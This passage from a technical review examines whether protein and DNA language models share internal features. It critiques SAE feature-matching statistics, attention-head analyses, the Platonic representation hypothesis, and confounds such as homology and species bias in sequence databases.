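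Preprocessing could affect the measured agreement. In BLOOMZ, another family of language models, agreement with vision models at middle layers increased with model size when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling the embeddings to equal length. Without clipping, agreement decreased with size, with correlations of $-1.00$ for CKA and $-0.92$ for neighbour overlap. Edamadaka and colleagues instead divided each embedding by its largest element. In a protein model with an outlier dimension, that element may often be the outlier, and the scale of every other coordinate would then depend on it. Repeating the comparison with and without the outlier dimensions would show how much of the agreement comes from them.

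Even a careful comparison of whole embedding spaces would not show which features produce the agreement. Suppose one model groups oxygen-binding proteins by a feature for the haem group, the iron-containing ring that holds the oxygen, and another groups them by a feature for the globin fold. Both would place haemoglobin next to myoglobin, and their neighbour lists could be identical. To find the difference, one would have to examine individual features, for example by testing both models on proteins that contain haem but lack the globin fold.

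## Agreement between individual features

The most direct test of whether two protein language models share individual features comes from a preprint that Steenwyk released in May 2026. Steenwyk trained SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and the 1.4-billion-parameter ESM-3, and reports that 78 per cent of features converge between the two models, compared with 14.2 per cent under a permutation null. The preprint concludes that the models share a biological vocabulary despite different architectures and training. However, it has not been peer reviewed, and the two models share a lineage.

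### Correcting the 78 per cent for chance

Some of the matches behind the 78 per cent must be accidental. Suppose that a share $s$ of features has a real counterpart, that the test always finds it, and that all other features match by accident at the null rate. Then

$$0.78 = s + (1 - s) \times 0.142, \qquad s = \frac{0.78 - 0.142}{1 - 0.142} \approx 0.74$$

Out of 100 features, about 74 would have a real counterpart, 4 would match by accident and 22 would have no match.

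This estimate could be too low or too high. If the test found only 90 per cent of the real counterparts, $s$ would rise to about 83 per cent. But a stricter null, such as one that shuffles only among residues with the same amino acid, would lower $s$. The table shows how the estimate changes with the null rate; all the null rates except the first are invented.

| Match rate under the null | Estimated share with a real counterpart |
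|---|---|
| 14.2% (reported) | 74% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 27% |

Steenwyk reports a p-value below 0.001, which means that shuffled data would almost never produce 78 per cent agreement. The p-value does not show whether the shuffle was strict enough.

A null of 14.2 per cent is also surprisingly high for a comparison over many residues. With 10,000 residues, the correlation between two unrelated features that are often active is typically within about 0.01 of zero, and even the best of 10,000 such candidates would reach only about 0.04. The null could be higher because the test set was small, because many features were active on only a few test residues, or because the threshold was very low. Any of these would weaken the evidence from a match. Alternatively, the shuffle may have left some real structure in place, which would make it a stricter control than a full shuffle.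 Steenwyk's abstract does not give the threshold, the layers, the matching rule, the number of SAE seeds or the test proteins, so readers cannot tell from the headline figures which explanation is right.

### What a correlation near 0.5 means

Steenwyk also reports that ESM-3 features correlate more strongly with ESM-2 features if they respond strongly to structure tokens, the symbols that describe the local shape around each residue. The correlation is 0.54 for the 15.2 per cent of features that respond most to these tokens and 0.45 for features that are insensitive to them. These figures are presumably averages over each feature's best match.

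If so, the two groups' averages limit how strict the matching can have been. If the groups together cover all of ESM-3's features, the overall average correlation is $0.152 \times 0.54 + 0.848 \times 0.45 \approx 0.46$. This average must be at least $0.78\,t$ if 78 per cent of features have a correlation of at least $t$ and none of the others has a negative correlation. So the threshold $t$ can be no higher than about 0.59, well below the 0.7 that studies of text models often require for a match. It could be higher only if the two groups leave out many features that match better.

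A correlation of 0.5 can describe several quite different relationships. Suppose that feature $a$ in one model is active at 1,000 of 100,000 residues. If every activation has the same strength, each of the following features in the other model would have a correlation of about 0.5 with it:

| Feature in the other model | Residues where both are active | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Active at 1,000 residues, half of them shared with $a$ | 500 | Two overlapping groups of zinc sites |
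| Active at 250 residues, all shared with $a$ | 250 | $a$ covers all kinases, the other feature one subfamily |
| Active at 4,000 residues, including all of $a$'s | 1,000 | $a$ covers one subfamily, the other feature all kinases |

In each of these cases, the two features are clearly related but don't represent the same thing. But the correlation can also be 0.5 when two features are active on exactly the same residues, for example if their strengths at those residues are independent and follow an exponential distribution. The two models would then represent the property at the same residues and differ only in how strongly they represent it. Comparing only which residues activate each feature, and not how strongly, would distinguish this case from the others.

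The 78 per cent is also higher than the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, and the 75 per cent that Gerasimov and colleagues found, for two SAEs trained on the same text model. It would be surprising if two different protein models shared more features than two SAEs trained on one model. The figure is probably higher because Steenwyk's rule accepts looser matches than the text studies, which compared feature directions.

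### What the shared features detect

Steenwyk reports that the convergent features contain nearly all of the models' information about protein function. The evidence is a test on functional sites, such as the residues that carry out catalysis. The test measures the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen functional site scores higher than a randomly chosen residue that is not one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

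The convergent features reached an AUROC of 0.925, and those found in only one model reached 0.661. An AUROC of 0.925 is good, but functional sites could still be a minority of the residues with high scores. For example, a predictor with that AUROC might find 78 per cent of the sites while also flagging 10 per cent of all other residues. If 1 per cent of residues were sites, only about 7 per cent of the flagged residues would be sites.

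The comparison may also favour the convergent features because they outnumber the unique ones by about three and a half to one. If each AUROC comes from a classifier that uses every feature in its group, the larger group has an advantage even if its features are no better individually. A fairer test would use random samples of convergent features, each as large as the unique group. To support the claim of "nearly all", one could also check whether adding the unique features to the convergent ones improves the predictions.

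The unique features scored only 0.661, which suggests that ESM-3 does not have many features of its own for functional sites. One might expect more because ESM-3, unlike ESM-2, learned to predict InterPro labels, which include many of these sites.

A feature can have an accurate description even if the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on text models with random weights, and descriptions of the resulting features could still predict well where the features were active. However, those features did not reappear when the SAE seed changed. A feature that recurs and matches a functional site is therefore better evidence of what a model has learned than one that only matches a site.

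### Structure tokens and gene ontology

The features that respond most to structure tokens also have more biological annotation. Steenwyk measured this with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of terms such as "zinc ion binding" that describe what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. A term is enriched for a feature if it is more common among the proteins that activate the feature than among proteins in general. For instance, if 5 per cent of all test proteins bind ATP but 30 of the 100 proteins that activate a feature do, ATP binding is enriched sixfold for that feature.

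Steenwyk found 134 enriched terms for the structure-token features and 29 for the structure-invariant ones. These counts overstate the number of separate discoveries because the terms form a hierarchy. For example, a feature for zinc-binding proteins can be enriched for zinc ion binding, metal ion binding and ion binding. Members of a protein family also usually share many terms, so a few of the family-specific features that Adams and colleagues found could produce many enriched terms, while a generic feature for helix boundaries might produce none.

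The correlations and annotations suggest that structure input did not give ESM-3 a separate set of features. The ESM-3 features that respond most to structure are the ones that best match features in ESM-2, which was trained without it. One explanation is that ESM-2 had already learned to infer those aspects of structure from sequences. Another is that these features are more active. SAEs may learn frequent, strong features more reliably, and correlations are easier to estimate when a feature is active on many residues. Comparing structure-token and structure-invariant features with similar activity levels would test this. The difference between the two groups is modest, since correlations of 0.54 and 0.45 correspond to 29 and 20 per cent of shared variance.

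Steenwyk also tested how structural information enters ESM-3. Disabling one attention head in the first layer, which processes geometry, changed the predicted secondary structure at 40 per cent of residues, compared with fewer than 17 per cent when random heads in that layer were disabled. Further interventions indicated that the features contribute to the model's computation, but this does not establish that their matches in another model play the same causal role.

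### Other comparisons among the ESM models

*Induction Meets Biology* comes closer to comparing causal roles, although it covers one task and an even more closely related pair of models, ESM-3 and ESM C. The task uses proteins in which a segment occurs twice, often with some amino acids substituted. The researchers masked one residue and studied how each model used the other copy to fill it in. When the copies differed, ESM-3 was right 79.0 per cent of the time and ESM C 79.7 per cent. Both had the most trouble with short segments whose copies had diverged a lot.

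The two models also solve the task in a similar way. In early layers, some attention heads collect information from fixed distances along the chain, and some neurons respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. In middle layers, a few heads find the corresponding residue in the other copy and raise the probability of that amino acid. Later layers adjust the prediction. Language models for text use the same kind of copying head, called an induction head, to continue repeated phrases, so this part of the mechanism may reflect how transformers handle repetition in general.

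One difference was that several ESM-3 neurons responded to glycine and proline, which tend to break helices, but no ESM C neuron matched that group. The researchers suggest the cause may be ESM-3's training on structure and function. This seems to conflict with Steenwyk's conclusion that structure input does not create new features, but it may not. The test defined helix breakers by their amino acids, without checking whether the residue was in or near a helix. It also gave each neuron only its best-scoring label, so a neuron that responded strongly to proline and weakly to glycine might count as a proline neuron. And ESM C could represent helix breakers as a direction spread over many neurons, which a search through single neurons would miss but an SAE might find.

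Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found a direction that recurs across families of ESM models. This direction, which they call a nativeness axis, orders sequences from familiar cellular proteins, through viral proteins, to shuffled and random sequences. It follows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts masked residues. The axis shows that a direction can recur because it tracks how well the models predict a sequence. Training on more viruses might change a viral protein's position on the axis without any change to the protein itself.

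### Bidirectional and left-to-right models

*Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* (ICML 2026) is the widest SAE comparison outside the ESM lineage. It trained TopK SAEs on ESM-2, RITA and ProtT5 at nine matched depths and measured the structural locality of their features. A feature is structurally local if the residues that activate it tend to be close together in the folded protein. ESM-2's features were more structurally local than RITA's at every depth. The difference also held for other settings of the measure, for proteins outside the training set and for SAEs with different starting weights.

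The study shows a difference in the kinds of features the models have, but it doesn't test whether any particular feature of ESM-2 has a counterpart in RITA. Suppose 60 of 100 features in ESM-2 are structurally local, compared with 40 of 100 in RITA. Anywhere from none to all 40 of RITA's local features could have exact counterparts in ESM-2. Even if two models' features were equally local on average, the models might not share any of them.

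Reading direction could plausibly explain the difference. Suppose residues 12 and 57 touch in the folded protein. ESM-2 can represent the contact at both positions, but RITA can represent it only at residue 57, because it has not yet read residue 57 when it reaches residue 12. A contact feature in RITA would therefore be active on half as many residues as its counterpart in ESM-2. Even if both models had learned exactly the same contacts, the two features would correlate at only about 0.71. That is just above a matching threshold of 0.7, so a test using that threshold could easily miss the pair.

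ProtT5 allows a better-controlled comparison. Its encoder reads in both directions and its decoder writes from left to right, but the two halves share their developers, training data and training run, unlike ESM-2 and RITA. The study found that the structural locality of encoder and decoder features crosses over at about 42 per cent of the depth. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) lists 24 layers for ProtT5, which puts the crossover around layer 10. The proposed explanation is that the decoder receives structural context from the encoder, and that this context fades in later layers as the decoder prepares to predict the next amino acid. This supports a role for reading direction and task, but the decoder depends on the encoder's output, so it is not an independent left-to-right model.

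The main comparison excluded ProtGPT2 because its tokens cover several residues. The usual way to get a value for each residue is to copy its token's activation. A feature active on the token MALW then appears active on four neighbouring residues, and all six pairs among them count as evidence that the feature is local in sequence. By this measure ProtGPT2's features seemed strongly local, but the effect reversed when only pairs of residues from different tokens were counted.

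The same copying would distort a matching test. If a feature in ESM-2 is active only on the tryptophan (W) in MALW, and its counterpart in ProtGPT2 appears active on all four residues, the correlation between them is at most about 0.5. The features would seem to match poorly because the two models divide the sequence differently.

### Attention heads across architectures

Researchers compared the internal parts of protein language models before they applied SAEs to them. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues studied attention heads in five transformers. At each residue, an attention head assigns weights that determine how much information it takes from other residues. Vig and colleagues collected the weights above 0.3 and checked how often they connected residues in contact, defined as residues within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein but at least six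 positions apart in the sequence.

| Model | Training data | Contacts, best head | Binding sites, average head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | Pfam | 44.7% | 13.2% |
| ProtAlbert | UniRef100 | 55.7% | 19.8% |
| ProtBert | UniRef100 | 58.5% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | BFD | 63.2% | 15.1% |
| ProtXLNet | UniRef100 | 44.5% | 6.2% |
| Background rate | | 1.3% | 4.8% |

In every model, the best head attended to contacts at least 34 times as much as the background rate would predict. Choosing the best of several hundred heads inflates this figure, but Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and compared the results with randomly shuffled attention weights. The models' training data contained no protein structures. Vig and colleagues suggest that attending to contacts helps a model predict masked amino acids, because residues in contact constrain each other.

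The result shows that all five models have heads that specialise in contacts, but these may not be the same contacts. One model's best head might connect neighbouring strands in a sheet and another's might connect packed helices, and both could still score 50 per cent. Vig and colleagues defined the property in advance and looked for it in each model, whereas Steenwyk matched features without first deciding what they should represent. Vig and colleagues also note that their analysis is associative and does not test whether the heads affect the models' predictions.

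The architectures differ more clearly in their attention to binding sites. ProtXLNet's heads focused on these sites much less than the other models' heads did. Its best head reached only 15.1 per cent, compared with 45.6 to 50.7 per cent for the three BERT models. Training data can't explain the difference, because ProtBert and ProtAlbert were trained on the same database as ProtXLNet. But ProtXLNet differs from them in both architecture and training task, and Vig and colleagues could not tell which was responsible.

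Features that reflect amino acid similarity also recur across model lineages. Vig and colleagues found that the more often evolution substitutes one amino acid for another, the more similarly TapeBert's attention tends to treat them. *Induction Meets Biology* later found neurons in ESM-3 and ESM C that respond to groups of interchangeable amino acids. TapeBert came from different developers than the ESM models and was trained on a different selection of sequences, so shared code or settings are less likely to explain the similarity.

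### Comparisons between DNA models

DNA models could show whether feature agreement extends beyond protein models, but most of the evidence is informal. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) trained an SAE on HyenaDNA and found features for single nucleotides, which it describes as consistent with earlier findings on Evo 2, a much larger DNA model. It also found features for binding motifs of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Hunklinger and Ferruz report that Evo 2 also has features that correlate with transcription factor motifs, and others with exons and introns, the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and cuts out, respectively.

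Neither source matches features between the two models. The nucleotide features are weak evidence of convergence because nucleotides are the models' input, and a model can have a feature for cytosine without having learned any biology. The motif features are more informative, but the two models' features could respond to different motifs or to different parts of the same one.

*Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026) compared five families of DNA models, including HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer, by testing what classifiers can recover from their embeddings. Across the models, accessibility differed consistently between promoters, where the cell starts reading a gene, and splice sites, where it cuts out introns. The models therefore share a pattern in what classifiers can decode, which is the weakest sense of sharing a feature.

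The best-controlled experiment compares models that differ only in their starting weights. Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, trained five models on English text and ten on plant DNA, five for each of two ways of dividing DNA into tokens. All fifteen had the same architecture, with 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Within each group of five, the models were trained on the same data in the same order.

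For each token, the researchers found the ten nearest tokens in each model's input embeddings and computed the Jaccard overlap, the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.54 for text, or about seven shared neighbours out of ten, and 0.39 or 0.41 for DNA, depending on the tokens, or just under six out of ten. Unrelated models would have an overlap of about 0.001, so even the DNA models agreed far more than chance. The gap between text and DNA was wider for the single nearest neighbour, which matched 75 per cent of the time for text and about 40 per cent for DNA.

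Rochkoulets and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard DNA is to predict. The text models' predictions differed from a uniform guess by more than 10 of a possible 12 bits, while the DNA models' predictions differed by about 3 bits with one kind of token and less than 1 bit with the other. When many tokens are plausible at each position, the data constrain the embeddings less, and the starting weights have more influence on the result.

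The experiment covers only the input embeddings, which do not depend on context, so it doesn't show whether features in later layers agree. One also can't repeat it directly on protein models that read single amino acids, because they have only about twenty tokens to compare. But it raises the possibility that features agree less for the proteins that models predict poorly. One could test this in Steenwyk's data by measuring agreement separately for proteins with high and low perplexity.

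### Protein comparisons that are still missing

No published study appears to have compared SAE features between protein language models that differ only in their random seed. *Enhancing the efficiency of protein language models with minimal wet-lab data* (2024) describes ESM-1v, a predecessor of ESM-2, as a set of five models trained with different seeds, which would give ten suitable pairs with the same architecture, task and training data. If such pairs shared about 78 per cent of their features under Steenwyk's rule, the differences between ESM-2 and ESM-3 would seem to matter little, but if they shared 95 per cent, those differences would account for a substantial loss of shared features.

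Studies that change one other factor at a time are also rare. *IsoPLM* trained protein models with different architectures at three sizes, using the same data and training recipe. It compared them using classifiers and benchmarks, and found that the apparent advantages of some designs shrank as the models grew. Matching SAE features across these models would test the effect of architecture far more cleanly than comparing ESM-2 with RITA. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* compared a protein model before and after three rounds of reinforcement learning, but those versions start from the same weights, so the comparison gives little evidence about independent training.

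Crosscoders could separate features shared between models from those specific to one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used them on text models, designating some features as shared in advance and giving those a lower sparsity penalty. No one seems to have trained a crosscoder on the protein models ESM-2 and RITA or directly matched their SAE features, although the structural-locality study trained SAEs on both models at nine matched depths.

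## Explanations from proteins and from the sequence databases

Steenwyk reports that most features of ESM-2 have a counterpart in ESM-3. This could be because both models have learned what proteins are like, or because both have learned what the sequence databases are like. The databases reflect the physics of folding, but also which proteins evolution happened to produce and which of those proteins biologists chose to sequence.

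### The Platonic argument

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the best-known argument that models converge because they describe the same reality. It has three premises:

1. All data are projections of one underlying reality. A photograph of a dog and a caption about the dog differ in form but come from the same scene.
2. The more tasks a model has to do well, the fewer representations can support all of them. Models trained on many tasks therefore have less room to differ.
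3. If one representation is best, large models are more likely to reach it than small ones, even when their architectures differ.

If neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, that would narrow the options further. As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The neighbour overlap between vision and language models was higher for more capable language models, but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement.

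They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world, which consists of a series of discrete events. Each kind of data records every event, and no two events produce the same record. The models learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, such a model gives observations $a$ and $b$ embeddings whose inner product is

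$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often the two occur together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are how often each occurs, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, and it is positive when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance would predict. Because images and text record the same events one for one, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the inner products that the two models learn.

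The proof doesn't hold when the data lose information. For that case, Huh and colleagues suggest the weaker claim that two models align only as far as their inputs share information and the models' capacity allows. In a preliminary test, language models aligned better with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

Huh and colleagues separate the claim that all good networks represent the world alike from the claim that their shared representation reflects reality. This is close to the distinction between architectural and epistemic universality. Critics mostly object to inferring the second claim from the first. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the appeal to an underlying reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a more modest reading, in which models converge on the structure that generates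 their observations. For a protein database, that structure includes the habits of the people who compiled it.

### The premises applied to proteins

The first premise fits proteins fairly well. A sequence, a solved structure and a laboratory measurement can all be observations of the same molecule. Folding and function also constrain which sequences survive. If a mutation stops haemoglobin from folding, its carriers tend to leave fewer descendants, so the surviving sequences contain indirect evidence about the forces that hold the protein together.

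But sequences and structures don't correspond one-to-one. Many different sequences fold into nearly the same shape, so a structure lacks much of the information in its sequence. A sequence also doesn't specify the temperature, the acidity or the other molecules in the cell. Under the weaker claim, a sequence model and a structure model should therefore agree only partly, however large they are.

It is less clear whether the premise about many tasks applies. Filling gaps in a kinase and in a membrane transporter are different problems, and Huh and colleagues count this kind of training as learning many tasks. But they also give protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow purpose, where a model might find shortcuts, including representations "detached from reality". One possible shortcut is to recall related sequences. This works for any protein with enough relatives in the training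 data, so adding more such proteins does not rule it out.

The argument also assumes that a model that fits more data will fit reality better. This holds if the data are a fair sample. If a database contains too many bacterial enzymes and too few viral proteins, a model that fits it perfectly will reproduce the imbalance.

The same problem affects the premise about size. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* (2025) suggests that smaller models may avoid some database biases because they have room for only the most general patterns. Two large models could therefore agree more than two small ones partly because both have learned more of the database's biases.

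### Four things a feature can track

A feature that recurs across models could track any of four things, or a mixture of them.

| What the feature tracks | Example | Would it support epistemic universality? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Greasy residues pack together away from water | Yes |
| Natural selection | The histidine that holds the haem iron in globins | Yes, if the protein's function depends on it |
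| Common descent | Two residues that one branch of a family inherited together, without any contact | No |
| What people sequenced and deposited | Higher probability for proteins from well-studied species | No |

Features that track selection need the most careful interpretation. A learner that predicts oxygen binding has to represent whatever holds the haem iron in place. This need not be a histidine, since some other haem proteins use a cysteine. But selection also acts on properties that don't matter to how a protein folds or works. For instance, proteins that cells produce in large amounts tend to contain more of the amino acids that take less energy to make. A feature for those amino acids would track something real, but a learner could predict a chain's shape and function without it.

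Common descent can create correlations that look like contacts. Consider a family with two branches and two positions, 12 and 57, that do not touch. The ancestor of one branch happened to have alanine (A) at position 12 and leucine (L) at position 57, the ancestor of the other had serine (S) and valine (V), and all their descendants have kept these residues. If each branch supplies half of the sequences, the PMI of alanine and leucine is

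$$\log \frac{0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

It would be 0 with no correlation. Any model trained on this family would learn to predict leucine from alanine, although neither residue affects the other.

Uneven sequencing changes the PMI values again, even though the proteins and their history stay the same. If biologists have sequenced 90 members of one branch and 10 of the other, the PMI is only 0.11 for alanine and leucine but 2.3 for serine and valine. The idealised proof would still predict that two models converge, but they would converge on values that depend on which proteins had been sequenced.

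Biologists who study coevolution have long known about this problem. *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families* (2014) attributes these spurious correlations to relatedness between species, repeated sequencing of strains of one species, and the non-random choice of species. A common remedy is to give a sequence less weight the more near-copies it has. In the example, this would weight the two branches equally and return the PMI to 0.69, correcting the uneven sequencing but leaving the correlation due to descent.

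Correcting for shared ancestry can change which model looks better. *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families* (2025) compared MSA Transformer, a language model that reads alignments of related sequences, with a Potts model. A Potts model is a much simpler statistical model of one protein family, with a term for each pair of positions. With explicit ancestry corrections, the Potts model was better than MSA Transformer at detecting interactions of physical origin.

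Protein language models only partly represent evolutionary descent. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* (2025) tested models on 114 datasets from the Pfam database of protein families and found that they capture broad evolutionary relationships within a family better than fine ones. Fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in the embeddings broadly reproduced the distances in conventional family trees. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that predicting likely residues is a different ability from working out how sequences are related. A model can therefore learn correlations caused by descent without representing the family tree.

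Structure databases also sample proteins unevenly. *A probabilistic view of protein stability, conformational specificity, and design* (2023) notes that the Protein Data Bank favours proteins that form crystals, which crystallography requires. Two models trained on solved structures could therefore share a feature that tracks how readily a protein crystallises.

### Stored statistics of families

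*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about what a protein language model has learned from protein families. It tests three explanations of how ESM-2 predicts which residues touch. The model could have learned the physics of folding, stored a model of coevolution for each whole family, or stored smaller models for pairs of interacting motifs, which different families can share.

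Physics alone would not explain why ESM-2 predicts structures better for proteins with many relatives in its training data. Physics alone also doesn't easily explain the predictions for certain isoforms, variants of a protein that a cell makes by splicing the gene's message differently. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two helices. Without them, greasy residues that are normally buried inside the protein would be exposed to water, so the rest of the chain probably can't keep its normal shape. Yet AlphaFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold all predicted that the rest of the chain would keep that shape, with structures within 0.49, 1.01 and 0.81 angstroms of the complete protein's. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern across 18 isoforms, although they had no laboratory structures of the isoforms to confirm that the predictions were wrong.

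This example matters for universality because three predictors from different teams predict nearly the same structure, and that structure is probably wrong. The complete myoglobins in their training data can explain the agreement, but the isoform's real shape can't. The agreement doesn't depend on one kind of input, since AlphaFold2 uses alignments of related sequences and the other two predictors rely on language models.

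Zhang and colleagues tested what ESM-2 has learned about pairs of residues by changing each residue of a protein to each of the twenty amino acids and recording how the model's predictions changed at every position. They call the resulting table the categorical Jacobian. The same procedure applied to a simple linear model of coevolution gives the strengths of that model's pairwise couplings, so the two models can be compared directly. For each of 1,431 proteins, they took the most confident predictions of contacts between residues far apart in the chain. On average, 80 per cent of ESM-2's predictions were right, compared with 67 per cent for linear models fitted to each family's alignment.

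Larger ESM-2 models also resembled the linear models more closely, until the resemblance levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. The Platonic argument predicts this convergence with size, but the models were approaching statistics computable from a family's alignment without any knowledge of physical forces.

To test whether ESM-2 needs to recognise the whole family, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two touching segments of 11 residues each, then gradually revealed more. For segments near each other in the chain, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once it had about 16 more residues on each side. Revealing these neighbouring residues was roughly three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. The contacts often appeared abruptly. With 13 extra residues on each side, ESM-2 did not predict a contact between two helices in the starch-binding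 protein SusD, but with 14 it predicted the contact fully.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 mainly looks up pairs of motifs, although they can't exclude that it also stores whole folds. A rough count of parameters makes this plausible. There are about 20,000 known families, with an average length of around 256 residues. Storing a $20 \times 20$ table for every pair of positions would take

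$$20{,}000 \times \frac{256 \times 255}{2} \times 400 \approx 261 \text{ billion parameters}$$

Storing only the residue pairs that touch, at four contacts per residue, would take about 4 billion parameters, and motifs that several families share would reduce that number further. ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion parameters.

On this account, models trained separately on the same families would tend to learn the same motif pairs, because each has too few parameters to store every family in full and so does better by learning pairs that many families share. Physics could still explain why those pairs are common. Two helices that fit together well may recur in unrelated families because the fit is stable, though related families may have inherited the pair from an ancient protein.

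In 2026, *Protein Language Models Encode Evolutionary Grammar but Conflate Topological and Thermodynamic Phases* examined how ESM-2 arranges 11,068 proteins, focusing on those without a single ordinary fold. Disordered proteins have no fixed shape, fold-switching proteins alternate between shapes, and knotted proteins have a chain that passes through a loop of itself. ESM-2 separated natural proteins from random sequences and ordered them by chemical composition, but it did not separate these three physically different groups from one another, because their sequence statistics overlap. SaProt, which also takes symbols for local structure as input, partly separated the groups whose shapes are static but did not separate those with several states.

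A second model could well make the same confusion, and a comparison of embedding spaces would count it as agreement. However, embeddings can contain information that their overall arrangement doesn't show. Villegas García found that one coordinate of protein models' embeddings correlates strongly with disordered regions, so ESM-2 may represent disorder at single residues even if it doesn't separate whole proteins by how disordered they are.

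There is also evidence that models learn more than how common each residue is. *Protein Language Models Capture Structural and Functional Epistasis in a Zero-Shot Setting* (2025) compared model scores with laboratory measurements of protein variants. The scores reflected epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on the rest of the sequence, even though the models had not been trained on such measurements. Epistasis is a real property of proteins, but it also causes positions to coevolve, so a model could learn it from the statistics of protein families.

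### Species bias and the nativeness axis

Species bias is the clearest example of a pattern that comes from sequencing choices. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*, found that models systematically give higher probabilities to proteins from some species, regardless of the protein. They traced the bias largely to how unequally the databases represent species. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species explained 26 to 69 per cent of the variance in probability, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

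If a model assigns a higher probability to an *E. coli* enzyme than to its counterpart from a little-studied microbe, the difference may therefore have nothing to do with how well either enzyme works. Public databases grew without a plan to sample protein diversity evenly (Arcadia Science, 2024). Models trained on UniRef inherit much of the same unevenness, so a feature for well-studied species could recur in all of them. Such a feature would be architecturally universal among those models but would fail the test for epistemic universality.

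The nativeness axis that Bigot and colleagues found in ESM models is the direction along which the embeddings vary most. In the 600-million-parameter ESM C, it accounts for 73 per cent of the variance across a test set of cellular, viral, shuffled and random sequences, and its rank correlation with perplexity is 0.96. They also report preliminary correlations for two models outside the ESM family, 0.90 in ProGen2, which reads left to right, and 0.95 in EvoDiff, which generates proteins by reversing a process of random corruption.

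This axis is one of the few directions found in models with such different training tasks. But a protein's position on it depends partly on the training data, and UniRef50 has about 119 clusters of cellular proteins for every viral cluster. Viral proteins fold and function well, so we would not expect a model that had learned about proteins in general to place them closer to shuffled sequences than it places cellular proteins.

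Bigot and colleagues argue that exposure during training is not the whole explanation. They tested 1,723 cellular proteins that entered Swiss-Prot after the release of ESM C. Their median perplexity was 5.3, compared with 3.2 for older cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones, so the model handles cellular proteins well even when it has not been trained on them. But a protein that is new to a database may still have many relatives there, and viral proteins have fewer. The effect of model size suggests that relatives matter. Larger models predicted human viral proteins better, but the improvement was uneven. Retroviral proteins were among those that improved the most, and Bigot and colleagues suggest this is because many of them have cellular relatives.

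The axis also reflects a real biological difference at its far end, since shuffled sequences rarely fold. It probably mixes two properties: whether a sequence could be a working protein and whether the databases contain many like it. Testing designed proteins that fold well but resemble nothing in nature would help to separate the two. The axis would mostly track foldability if these proteins fell among the cellular ones, and similarity to known sequences if they fell near the viral or shuffled ones.

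### Relatives as neighbours

Homology causes a particular problem for comparisons of whole embedding spaces. Haemoglobin and myoglobin will be close together in any sensible protein model because their sequences are related. Shi and colleagues point out that in the comparison by Edamadaka and colleagues, a protein's 25 nearest neighbours may simply be its close relatives. Shi and colleagues therefore propose comparing each model with a reference that ranks proteins by sequence identity, the share of matching residues in an alignment of two sequences. They have not run this test.

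A small invented example shows what the reference would add. Nine proteins belong to three families of three, and each protein's four nearest neighbours are listed for two models. In both lists, the protein's two relatives come first. The other two neighbours in each list come from the six unrelated proteins, and on average the two lists have one of these neighbours in common.

| Comparison | Shared neighbours, out of 4 | Overlap |
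|---|---|---|
| Expected if the two lists are unrelated | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Expected if the models agree only about families | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Observed | 3.00 | 0.75 |

If the models agree only about families, they share both relatives and, by chance, an average of $2 \times 2/6 \approx 0.67$ of the other neighbours. The observed overlap is 0.25 above the value for unrelated lists, but only 0.08 above the value for this case. Homology therefore accounts for two thirds of the apparent agreement. If each list had two neighbours instead of four, the overlap would be 1.0 even for models that agree only about families.

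The reference based on sequence identity would perform like a model that has learned only the families. It would find the relatives and order the unrelated proteins more or less arbitrarily, so its expected overlap with either model would be about 0.67. An ordinary shuffle can't show this overlap because it breaks up the families. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that a baseline should preserve whatever structure two models would share for reasons unrelated to convergence.

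However, *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models* (2025) found that distances between embeddings correlate only weakly with similarity scores from sequence alignment, especially when the similarity is low. Models therefore do not simply copy sequence identity, and they could agree about distant proteins for reasons other than homology. The finding is less reassuring for the 25 nearest neighbours, which are likely to include the most similar sequences.

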